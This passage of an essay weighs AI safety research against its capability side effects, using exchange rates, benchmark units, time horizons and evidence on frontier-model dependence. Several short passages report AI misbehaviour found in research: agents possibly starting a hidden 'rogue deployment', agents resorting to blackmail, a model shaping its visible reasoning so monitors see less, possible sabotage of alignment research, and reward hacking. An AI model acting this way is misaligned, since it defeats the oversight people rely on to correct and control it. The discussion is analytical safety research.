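Someone whose main aim is to avoid doing harm should therefore rank such projects by their ratio. Suppose *X* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. A project that adds 2 units of safety and 0.1 of capability has a ratio of 20, so it is practically certain to help, but it is worth only 1 unit on average. A project that adds 60 units of safety and 4 of capability has a ratio of 15 and a 75% chance of helping. It is worth 20 units on average, but −20 if *X* is 20. I'd choose the second, but a person who worries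 about human extinction could reasonably choose the first. Hendrycks said he might just be particularly risk-averse.

He wanted researchers to go further than a high ratio and aim explicitly for no measurable gain in general capabilities, because he didn't trust them to weigh the two effects fairly. Companies compete and have strong incentives to make models more capable, and people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do. He thought a clear rule was especially important if the field was to grow to many researchers. In another discussion, a defender of measuring both effects complained that researchers had got away with asking others to trust their private calculations and intuitions, which are unreliable in deep learning.

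How much a rule helps depends on the projects available. Suppose *X* is 2, and researchers propose ten projects of each of these kinds:

| Kind | Safety | Capability | True value of each | Value as its researchers see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | +2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Good mixed | +6 | +1 | 4 | 11 |
| Bad mixed | +3 | +2.5 | −2 | 3.5 |

The last column assumes that researchers see twice the real safety gain and half the real capability gain. If they decide for themselves, they do every project, for a total of 20 + 40 − 20 = 40. Under a rule against any capability gain, they do only the pure projects, for a total of 20. The rule does worse even though the researchers' judgement is badly biased. It would do better only if there were more than 20 bad mixed projects, or if the people barred from mixed projects could find enough pure ones. If all 20 of them found a new pure project worth 2,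 the total under the rule would be 60.

A funder could also correct for the bias. Researchers who double the safety gain and halve the capability gain multiply the ratio by four, so the funder could require a claimed ratio of 8 instead of 2. The good mixed projects, with a claimed ratio of 24, would pass, and the bad ones, with 4.8, would fail. This seems better than banning both, but the funder has to know roughly how much researchers overstate their ratios. Researchers could also inflate their claims further once they heard about the higher bar, which is harder to do with a benchmark result.

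### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered that the question should be settled with numbers. He hadn't seen any reasonable rough calculation that supported so much emphasis on capabilities externalities. He compared the rule to deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. He had some sympathy for that view, but didn't think most of the good arguments for it applied here.

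He later set out a calculation of his own. Suppose that safety researchers are 10% of all AI researchers, and that their by-products speed up capabilities a tenth as much as if they worked on capabilities directly. While they make a month of safety progress, they bring capabilities forward by 0.01 months. Christiano's conservative guess was that a month of faster capabilities does 10 times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. In months of safety progress, the result is

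$$1 - 10 \times (0.1 \times 0.1) = 0.9$$

The by-products cancel a tenth of the benefit. If safety researchers are 1% of the total, the by-products cancel a hundredth, which is about what Christiano estimated after further corrections. On these numbers, it makes sense to choose the project with the smaller side effect when two are otherwise equal, but not to give up whole topics.

He thought the most important disagreement was about how large the by-products are. Other people seemed to believe that safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as if they worked on them directly, or even ten times as much when the alignment work is good. In the example, the harm would cancel the benefit if the first belief were true, and would be ten times as large if the second were.

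Christiano was replying to critics who had argued that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. His calculation accounts for this because it includes the by-products of the whole field. It is weaker as a guide to individual projects, since a few, such as RLHF, may cause most of the acceleration. Funders therefore have a reason to examine those few closely, but they can do so without applying a rule to everyone.

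The critics also argued that advancing capabilities should require far stronger evidence than other choices, because money and prestige make it easy to find excuses. They compared it to stealing for a good cause. A participant who had worked on alignment at DeepMind had not found that the incentives there worked this way, and wanted arguments about the actual effects instead of the burden of proof. One researcher who makes publication decisions case by case called this "super annoying and stressful", but far better than a blanket policy.

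Christiano did sympathise with a narrower rule, that researchers shouldn't build larger models sooner in order to study their safety problems. The capability gain is bigger when people are trying to produce it, and most of the safety research can wait until someone else builds the models. Suppose a study would add 10 units of safety this year but 9 if researchers waited a year. Building the larger model now gains only 1 unit of safety, so if it also adds 2 units of capability, it is worthwhile only if *X* is below 0.5. A ban on all capability by-products would mean that nobody concerned with safety ever did some kinds of safety research, because those kinds will always have such by-products.

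## Units for safety and for capability

Christiano's exchange rate, *X*, is a number of units of safety per unit of capability, so a reviewer has to choose the units before estimating it. Recording safety gains as fractions instead of percentage points divides both *X* and every project's ratio by 100, so the same projects pass and their order doesn't change. But a change of units that stretches one part of a scale more than another can reverse the order.

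### Percentage points and nines

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest thinking about reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.99% is four nines. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

Suppose method A raises one system's success rate on a safety task from 90% to 95%, and method B raises another system's from 99% to 99.9%. Both also add one unit of capability, so each method's ratio equals its safety gain. In percentage points, A scores 5 and B scores 0.9, but in nines, A scores 0.30 and B scores 1.

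| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% → 95% | 99% → 99.9% |
| Gain in percentage points | 5 | 0.9 |
| Gain in nines | 0.30 | 1 |
| Average number of uses up to the first failure | 10 → 20 | 100 → 1,000 |
| Chance of no failure in 10 uses | 35% → 60% | 90% → 99% |
| Chance of no failure in 100 uses | 0.003% → 0.6% | 37% → 90% |

The right scale depends on how much harm a failure does. If each failure does the same limited harm, percentage points give the right ranking, because A prevents 5 failures in every 100 uses and B prevents 0.9. If one failure would end everything, the right measure is the chance of having none. Over 10 uses, A increases that chance more than B does. Over 100 uses, the first system will almost certainly fail at least once even with A, so B is far more valuable.

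Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the returns to more reliability don't diminish steeply for permanent catastrophes, because if such a catastrophe can happen at any time with the same small probability, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. But counting in nines can make work on systems that are already very safe look more valuable than it is. Going from 0% to 90% success and going from six nines to seven both add one nine, but the first prevents 90 failures in 100 uses and the second prevents 9 in 10 million.

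### Labour and benchmark points

Gooen and Shovelain did not define the units in their model, but they sometimes counted in papers, as when a safety paper also produces 0.3 papers' worth of AGI research. A reviewer can at least guess at such amounts by estimating how long a competent researcher would have needed to get each result.

Labour is a flawed unit because it measures what people put into research, and a year of work can produce nothing. One of the two explained in the comments that their units stood for the significance of research, not the effort behind it. This avoids the problem but provides no way to count the units. They didn't estimate the input values either.

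Labour is also becoming a less stable unit as AI does more of the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress roughly doubled. A researcher-month in 2026 produces more than one in 2023, but these two figures give very different estimates of how much more.

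Benchmark points measure results, but a point's value depends on where it falls on the scale. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Scores rose 11.5 points from GPT-2 (32.4%) to GPT-3 (43.9%), but 3.8 points from GPT-4 (86.4%) to GPT-4.1 (90.2%). Guessing gives 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

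Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, corrects for guessing and ceilings in its analysis of a different test with the formula

$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p_{\text{raw}} - \text{guessing}}{\text{maximum} - \text{guessing}}\right)$$

On MMLU, the adjusted scores are 11% for GPT-2, 28% for GPT-3, 90% for GPT-4 and 96% for GPT-4.1. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is three times as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 in percentage points, but only a quarter as large in nines. A project that caused either step would have a very different ratio on the two scales, even if everyone agreed about its safety gain.

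### Standard deviations and training compute

Researchers often compare gains on tests with different scales by dividing each gain by that test's standard deviation, the typical spread of scores among models. Ren and colleagues did this before combining their capability benchmarks. The result depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose a project adds 6 points to a safety score and 2 to a capability score. Among a broad set of old and new models, the standard deviations are 12 and 10, so the gains are 0.5 and 0.2 and the ratio is 2.5. Among only the newest models, the standard deviations are 3 and 4, so the gains are 2 and 0.5 and the ratio is 4.

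It is also a mistake to treat one standard deviation of safety as worth one of capability. If every model does about equally badly on a safety test, a tiny improvement will be several standard deviations and still leave every model unsafe.

Researchers can check whether a summary score for capability predicts anything, but they can't test a safety score against catastrophes that haven't happened. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used two capability scores (the principal component of many benchmarks and Elo ratings from human votes) as intermediate steps in predicting how well AI agents would do. They backtested their forecasting methods by using older data to predict results that were already known.

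Equivalent training compute is the extra computing power that would have produced the same gain without the new method. If a capability score rises by *b* points for each tenfold increase in compute, a method that adds Δ*C* points is equivalent to multiplying compute by

$$m = 10^{\Delta C / b}$$

If *b* is 10, a method that adds 3 points has about the same effect as doubling compute. Compute is a sensible unit for capability because developers already weigh better methods against larger computers.

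Measuring gains by the equivalent increase in compute works badly for safety. If a safety score rises by only 2 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a method that adds 6 points is worth 1,000 times the compute. Suppose the same method also adds 3 points of capability, which is worth twice the compute. Its safety-to-capability ratio is then 500 in multiples of compute, about 10 in powers of ten, and 2 in the original points. And if larger models do worse on a safety test, as they have on some tests of sycophancy, no amount of extra compute is equivalent to a safety gain.

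Outsiders can't always calculate it for capability either, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

### Months and probabilities

The units so far give safety and capability a common name at most. Both can be counted in "points", but we still don't know how many points of one offset a point of the other. Only time and the probability of catastrophe begin to measure both on the same scale.

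Capability can be measured by how many months sooner a project brings powerful AI, and safety by how many months sooner it brings the knowledge of how to make that AI safe. These are easier to compare than test scores. A project that gains three months of safety knowledge and loses one month of preparation has probably helped, though a month of one can be worth more than a month of the other.

The amount of progress made in a month also changes. Suppose a capability index rises by 12 points a year, so a method that adds 1 point is worth a month of progress. If the index then starts rising by 23 points a year, the same method is worth about 16 days. A reviewer who still used the old conversion would overstate the acceleration from the method by almost a factor of two.

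Measuring both effects as changes in the probability of catastrophe removes the remaining difference. A project that lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points through its safety results and raises it by 0.005 points through its effect on capabilities has a ratio of 4. Because the ratio is above 1, the project lowers the risk overall. Percentage points are the right scale here, even for permanent disasters, because a drop from 10% to 9% prevents a catastrophe in the same share of possible futures as a drop from 2% to 1%. However, nobody can observe this probability, and informed people disagree about it enormously.

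### Estimating an exchange rate

Probabilities are still useful as a bridge between units that people can estimate more directly. Let *r* be the increase in risk from each month of acceleration, and *q* the fall in risk from each researcher-year of safety work. The exchange rate is then

$$X = \frac{r}{q} \quad \text{researcher-years of safety work per month of acceleration}$$

A funder could estimate *r* by asking forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives on the date they expect, and how likely one would be if something delayed AGI by a year. The second question has to be about a delay in the same world, because if forecasters are asked about worlds where AGI arrives later, their answers will also reflect the reasons it came later, for instance that it was harder to build. The funder could estimate *q* by asking the same people how much a given amount of extra safety research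 would lower the risk.

Suppose the forecasters put the risk at 10% with no delay and 9.4% with a year's delay, so *r* is 0.05 percentage points per month. They also estimate that 1,000 extra researcher-years of safety work would lower the risk by 1 percentage point, so *q* is 0.001 points per researcher-year. *X* is then 50 researcher-years per month. A project that supplies 20 researcher-years' worth of safety progress and brings AGI forward by three days, or a tenth of a month, has a ratio of 200 researcher-years per month of acceleration. This is four times *X*, so the project passes easily.

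These inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. If *r* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2 and *q* anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.01, *X* could range from 1 to 400, and at 400 the project does harm.

Few estimates have been published, and the clearest is Christiano's conservative guess of 10 months of safety progress per month of acceleration. With the 300 alignment researchers that Steiner counted in 2023, ten months of the field's work is 250 researcher-years, so the example project would narrowly fail. A larger field would make *X* higher, unless each person's work were worth less. Christiano deliberately chose a number unfavorable to his own argument, so a best estimate would presumably be lower. His figure also compares the two effects directly and does not measure how much either changes the risk.

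A company's decision to delay a model may suggest its exchange rate between safety and capability. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safeguards. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow.

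We can learn little about *X* from this. The delay and the extra safety work both reduce risk, and Anthropic gave up some of its commercial lead to get them. We can infer that it valued the two benefits together more than that lead, but not how it valued one against the other. Because smaller research projects continued, the company expected to recover part of the lost time, so the real delay to its capabilities is shorter than six weeks.

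### Capability on a single scale

Capability measurement has improved a lot because researchers can now combine tests of very different difficulty. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It belongs to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. A standard version gives each model *m* a capability *C<sub>m</sub>* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a slope *a<sub>b</sub>*, then chooses the values that best predict the scores:

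$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Suppose an old model gets 50% on an easy test and a newer one gets 90%. On a hard test, the newer model gets 10% and the latest model gets 50%. With a slope of 1 on both tests, the newer model is 2.2 units above the old one, and the latest model is 2.2 units above the newer one. The latest model is therefore 4.4 units above the old one, even if nobody has given those two the same test.

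The method doesn't assume that capabilities grow steadily with time or compute, so researchers can use it to look for accelerations. Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI later found that the best score on the public index, which uses larger numbers for the same idea, had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Growth sped up in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning.

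The index is much better at comparing generations of models than at rating projects. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. Most single research projects will have an effect far smaller than that range, so a researcher would have to test the same model with and without the new method to measure its effect. Equal steps on the index are also equal only in terms of test results, so a step from 150 to 155 may add more or less danger than one from 130 to 135.

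Anthropic has its own version, AECI. According to a digest titled *Epoch AI*, it uses around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used AECI to measure how much the company's progress had accelerated. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate, which allows for more than statistical error, was about 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

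Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. On a simple reading, a speed of 2 would have been about 1.2 without AI.

METR also cautioned that AECI may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. METR treated the staff's claim of a 12-fold boost as very weak evidence, because it came from quick answers to informal polls and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

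Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

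The result still surprised some well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi also notes that including unreleased models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who converts capability gains into months using only public models would therefore use an outdated rate.

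### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki's proposal to track capability by perplexity, which OpenAI published in November 2026, is simpler. Researchers calculate perplexity from the probabilities a model gives to the pieces of text that actually come next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive pieces of text, its perplexity is 4. This means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, about 1.39 here.

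GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's internal codebase, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until people reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

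Perplexity can still measure improvement after models answer nearly every question on an ordinary benchmark correctly. But it must have a floor, since no one can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where that floor is. The relative size of two gains depends on it. If the floor were zero, a fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 8% of the remaining loss, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 9%. If the floor were 0.6, they would remove 21% and 44%, so the second gain would look about twice as large as the first.

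Kaplan replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. The best evidence is the gap between loss and AECI. Besides the OpenAI models, Kaplan compared Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. A cap on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

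Kaplan also objects that developers could game the measure, since a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their scores. According to IT之家, he warned too that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) raises the related problem that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

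Loss figures from different companies aren't comparable either, because the companies test on different text and, as thezvi points out, tokenize it differently. Only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. Within one company, loss would still be a reasonable denominator for rating research on pretraining, though not on later steps such as RLHF.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including an index of capabilities after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. This approach seems a better way to decide when to slow down, but it doesn't produce the single number that a ratio needs.

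### The nearest equivalents for safety

Safety has no measure as good as the Epoch index. Anthropic's automated misalignment score is probably the closest to a single number, but nobody has shown how much the drop in this score from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2 changes the risk of a catastrophe. Models' awareness of being tested also makes the drop hard to interpret. That awareness matters less for capability scores, because a model generally can't solve a hard problem just by realising it is being tested.

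A common index would also be harder to build for safety than for capability. One score accounts for most of the variation in capability tests but less than half of it in safety tests, so a safety index would leave out more of the variation.

The most careful independent assessments state their conclusions in words. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its study of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's conclusion was that the companies' own AI agents could plausibly have begun a very limited "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without anyone knowing, and might have had a motive to do so. This conclusion is more relevant to catastrophe than any benchmark score in the previous sections, but a funder can't subtract last year's conclusion from this year's to get a safety gain. Pachocki's proposal also uses a number for capability and a verbal milestone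 for safety.

Nines would be a natural scale for safety if researchers could measure small enough failure rates. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses (three nines), they need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Six nines requires about 3 million. The tests must also resemble real use, and the failures that matter most may occur only in situations that nobody thought to test.

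Measuring safeguards is more practical. Researchers can have a model attempt forbidden actions in a controlled setting and record what share of the attempts a monitor catches. Raising that share from 90% to 95% is a gain of 5 points, or 0.30 nines, the same as method A's. Kaplan thinks that strengthening separate monitoring models as AI systems grow can help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping from a restricted environment or tampering with an evaluation. But Kaplan reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked to, so a catch rate measured on one model may overstate the rate for the next.

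## The choice of time horizon

A reviewer has to choose a time horizon, the date or event after which gains no longer count, because the safety and capability gains from research both change over time. A monitor that catches 95% of one model's forbidden actions may catch a smaller share of the next model's. Capability gains change as other people build on a result or replace it.

### One project over three periods

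Suppose a project finds a better way to get chatbots to follow instructions, ten years before very powerful AI arrives. In the first year, chatbots make fewer harmful mistakes and become a little more useful. Over the next four years, the extra revenue pays for larger models. After that, other researchers build the method into a technique for supervising systems much more capable than people, and the safety gain becomes far larger. The table shows the running totals, using an exchange rate of 1 for the weighted difference.

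| Effects counted over | Safety | Capability | Ratio | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Five years | 9 | 12 | 0.75 | −3 |
| Ten years, until very powerful AI arrives | 40 | 16 | 2.5 | 24 |

The project helps over one year, does harm over five and helps a great deal over ten. If *s<sub>t</sub>* and *c<sub>t</sub>* are the effects that appear in year *t*, the ratio over *H* years is

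$$\text{ratio}(H) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_H}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_H}$$

As long as capability keeps rising, an extra year raises the cumulative ratio only if that year's own ratio is higher. Years two to five add 3 units of safety and 10 of capability, a ratio of 0.3, which lowers the cumulative ratio. Years six to ten add 31 and 4, a ratio of almost 8, which raises it again.

The capability effects of alignment research may come especially early. According to *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, once companies can get an AI system to do what people want, they almost instantly use that ability to ship products faster and build better tools for their own developers. The benefit for much stronger systems comes later, if at all. A reviewer who only cares about those systems would count the first year's 6 units of safety as zero, and a one-year score would then make nearly all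 useful alignment research look bad.

Someone worried about catastrophe would naturally count effects up to the arrival of very powerful AI, because the safety knowledge has to exist by then. But that row of the table takes the most guesswork. A benchmark can help with the one-year row, but it doesn't help predict what other researchers will do with the method in year eight.

### What a result unlocks

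In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner explains such later effects with an imaginary game played on a technology tree, a diagram of which technologies lead to others. Players start on the left and unlock a technology faster if they have strong connections to its prerequisites. Red and yellow technologies are both forms of superintelligent AI, and the aim is for humanity to unlock a yellow one before a red one. The hastiest researchers start building either kind as soon as it becomes available.

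This is hard because players have different aims. Some want to unlock as many technologies as possible, some want a profitable one, and some want the nearest superintelligence of either colour. Steiner calls a technology good if getting it for free would improve the chance of winning, given the state of the game and how the other players behave.

Suppose a new result makes both the yellow and the red technology possible, and that yellow then takes 40 researcher-years to develop and red takes 60. If ten people work on each, yellow arrives after four years and red after six. If 30 people work on red instead, it arrives after two years and everyone loses. The result would get the same benchmark scores in both cases, but its value depends on who builds on it.

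Steiner advises a strong player to take the shortest path to yellow that doesn't pass too close to red. He advises a weak player to work out where the main line of research is heading and help the yellow technologies there. Nobody has an exact map of the tree, so players also need rules that use information close at hand, such as the safety-to-capability ratio. Steiner suggests also asking whether other people would like to use the research, and how they would use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. He worries less about making existing products 5% better than about unlocking entirely new capabilities.

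People confuse short-term and long-term effects partly because they use "dual use" in three ways, which Steiner separates:

- In the technology-tree sense, a dual-use technology is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies.
- Outside AI alignment, the phrase usually means that people can use the technology itself for good or harm. Nuclear technology, for instance, can produce electricity or bombs.
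- Many alignment researchers apply it to any work that advances both alignment and capabilities, often as measured on current systems.

A ratio based on benchmarks measures dual use in the alignment researchers' sense. It can miss dual use in the technology-tree sense. For example, the work on induction heads did not raise any model's scores, but it helped the developers of Hyena. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a method can make today's models both safer and more capable but lead to no further advances.

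The time horizon also affects how much credit a laboratory gets for secrecy. Keeping a risky finding private improves its ratio only until someone else discovers it, and Steiner thinks secrets lose their value quickly. A laboratory that keeps a result secret for one year can claim the full benefit in a one-year score but perhaps a fifth of it in a five-year score.

### Starting early or waiting

One argument for early safety work is that building safety into a design takes less labour than adding it afterwards. Suppose a change to a training method takes 1 unit of labour now, but 10 units once companies have built their products and tools around the old method. Starting now saves 9 units, but a reviewer will count that saving only if the time horizon extends to when the later change would have been needed. However, AI designs change quickly, and safety features for an abandoned design are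 worth little. In this example, early work saves labour on average only if the design has more than a 10% chance of lasting.

Another argument is that some research has to happen in sequence, as Soares said of problems that take 25 years however many people work on them. The first step might have no effect on safety for 20 years, so a five-year ratio would score it zero. As a rule of thumb for recognising such work, *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) suggests that observing how current systems behave is easy to split among many people, while work that needs the right theory or concepts is more sequential.

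A commenter asked whether capability research also depends on a long sequence of insights. If it does, a by-product that only helps with the parallel work wouldn't make AGI arrive sooner, and the project's long-run capability gain would be close to zero. The commenter suspected that Soares would think few such insights remain. In that case, nearly any capability result can save time, and safety research has more sequential work left than capability research.

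Christiano, by contrast, thought most research on stronger models could wait until somebody else built them. In the meantime, researchers could do whatever works well on current models, design experiments that would detect problems faster, and prepare to study the stronger models. He thought researchers have a systematic incentive to overvalue being first to the easy findings.

In the earlier example, waiting a year cut a study's safety gain from 10 units to 9. The early study gets credit for all 10 units under a one-year score, but only for the 1 unit gained by not waiting under a ten-year score.

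Christiano's and Soares's arguments are compatible because they apply to different research. Theoretical problems that take a long time to solve are a reason to start now, while quick experiments on models that don't exist yet can usually wait.

### Whether safety needs capability first

Some people think waiting is a mistake because safety research can't make much progress without stronger models. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, though he also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. On this view, a long-term score should count a capability gain today partly as safety progress.

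*What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help* sets out and strongly rejects one version of the argument. In this version, researchers need to understand how AGI works before they can align it, and the necessary capability research will go more slowly now than in a future with more computing power. Delaying that research might therefore lead to a sudden burst of progress, with too little time to use the new understanding to make AGI safe.

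A participant in the discussion under Soares's post considered the period from when people understand the basic shape of the first AGI to when it becomes strongly superintelligent, and thought each doubling of it might be worth 0.5–1% of the future. Another reader asked why capability research by safety-minded people would lengthen this period rather than bring both its beginning and its end forward. If the research brings each forward by a year, the period stays the same length and everybody has a year less to prepare.

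A 2026 study tested how often safety research has needed the strongest models. It collected 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. An AI model, GPT-5.6-sol, read each one and rated how much its central result depended on advanced capabilities. It could not classify 44 of them, which left 477.

| Score | Meaning | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
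| 1 | Needed no experiments on AI models | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models behind the frontier were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | Needed frontier capabilities or access | 13 | 2.7% |

Using a frontier model wasn't enough for a paper to score 4. A study of blackmail by AI agents included several leading models but scored 3, because weaker models resorted to blackmail too. A paper on training a model to reason about safety rules before it answers scored 4, because it depended on o1, then OpenAI's best reasoning model.

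The share that needed the frontier was higher among the most-cited quarter of papers, at 7.3%, and highest in research on controlling and monitoring AI systems, at 8.9%. The latter makes sense because it is hard to test a safeguard against a model too weak to get round it. None of the 43 theoretical papers needed the frontier.

The scoring has clear weaknesses. The researcher checked only ten labels by hand, agreeing with five and differing by one level on the rest. None of the ten involved a score of 4, so nobody has checked the most important category against human judgement. That category did stay small when the researcher changed the instructions. In a sample of 100 papers, 5% scored 4 under instructions that favoured finding frontier dependence, and none did under neutral or stricter instructions. The study also can't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where frontier-dependent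 research is most likely to be.

These results are good evidence against the claim that most safety researchers need the newest model. They are weaker evidence about longer-term capability progress, because the frontier moves. A 2025 experiment on a model well behind the frontier could still have been impossible in 2020. Capability progress seems to have made new experiments possible in this way, since contributions with a score of 1 or 2 fell from 88% of the total before 2023 to 61% in 2023, around when capable chat models became available. Safety research benefited from that advance, but as Christiano argued, it could do so without safety researchers making the advance.

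### Speeding up the capabilities that help

A more selective proposal is to speed up only the capabilities that safety researchers need. Part of the reasoning, which Joe Carlsmith describes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that humans probably won't have enough time if AI massively speeds up the development of stronger AI while safety still depends on slow, scarce human labour. Carlsmith uses the phrase "AI for AI safety" for using AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem.

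Carlsmith's first goal is AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Such an AI should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it could then do much of the remaining work. He would start with experimental research, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate ordinary science, and use the results to help automate conceptual research, which people can evaluate almost only by thinking about it. He warns that the AI might sabotage the research or that people might not leave enough time for it, so he considers restraint in developing capabilities extremely important. His plan is for using stronger AI once it exists, and people can accept the plan without wanting stronger AI sooner.

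Abram Demski went further in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), suggesting that safety researchers might work on certain capabilities themselves. He wanted to reduce "slop", output that looks right but isn't. When he asked models for mathematical proofs, they often produced convincing ones that assumed their conclusions. He feared that a company would ask such a system how to align a superintelligence, believe its plausible but wrong answer and carry on. Models that signal when their answers may be wrong would help everyone make fewer mistakes, including capabilities researchers.

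The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that "AI that produces slop" is almost another name for AI that doesn't work very well. He asked why a system whose safety ideas only sound good would have any better ideas for improving itself. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether an improvement works now, but not whether it will cause trouble later. Slop that fails at once does no harm because people throw it away, so the danger comes from slop that passes every short-term test.

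Demski and Byrnes disagree about how much sooner each kind of ability would arrive. One reader took Demski to mean that researchers might bring helpful abilities forward by three days while also bringing dangerous ones forward by one. Byrnes thought the ratio was one to one, because the main ability that dangerous systems still lack is understanding complex subjects correctly, which is what Demski wanted to improve.

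A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose people produce 1 unit of safety research a month until helpful AI arrives in month 20, and *k* units a month from then until dangerous AI arrives in month 24. The total is 20 + 4*k*. If a project brings helpful AI forward by three months and dangerous AI by one, the total becomes 17 + 6*k*, which is better whenever *k* is above 1.5. If it brings both forward by three months, the total is 17 + 4*k*, which is worse for any *k*. In general, if the project brings helpful AI forward by *a<sub>h</sub>* and dangerous AI by *a<sub>d</sub>*, it increases the total when

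$$\frac{a_h}{a_d} > \frac{k}{k-1} \qquad (k > 1)$$

If AI makes safety research ten times faster, the project needs to bring helpful abilities forward by only 1.11 days for each day it brings dangerous ones forward, though a ratio of exactly 1 is never enough.

A critic on LessWrong gave several reasons to doubt that researchers can get this advantage. AI systems struggle with capability research and safety research for similar reasons, such as poor reasoning about questions with no checkable answer. Gains from training also spread from one skill to another. Practice on logic puzzles has improved models' performance on unrelated mathematics tests, and asking models to think step by step helped inspire reasoning models. A technique for making AI better at philosophy might also improve its other skills. Some protective work also takes calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause or developing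 ways to verify how companies use their computing power. The calculation above leaves out this work, which loses a month whenever dangerous AI arrives a month sooner.

The critic also noticed an inconsistency. Supporters sometimes say that these abilities are quite easy to improve because companies neglect them, but also that outsiders could hardly speed up companies that have already spent billions looking for easy gains. Both can be true only if the abilities that help safety research are largely separate from those that help capability research, which is the point in dispute.

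### Which research AI will automate first

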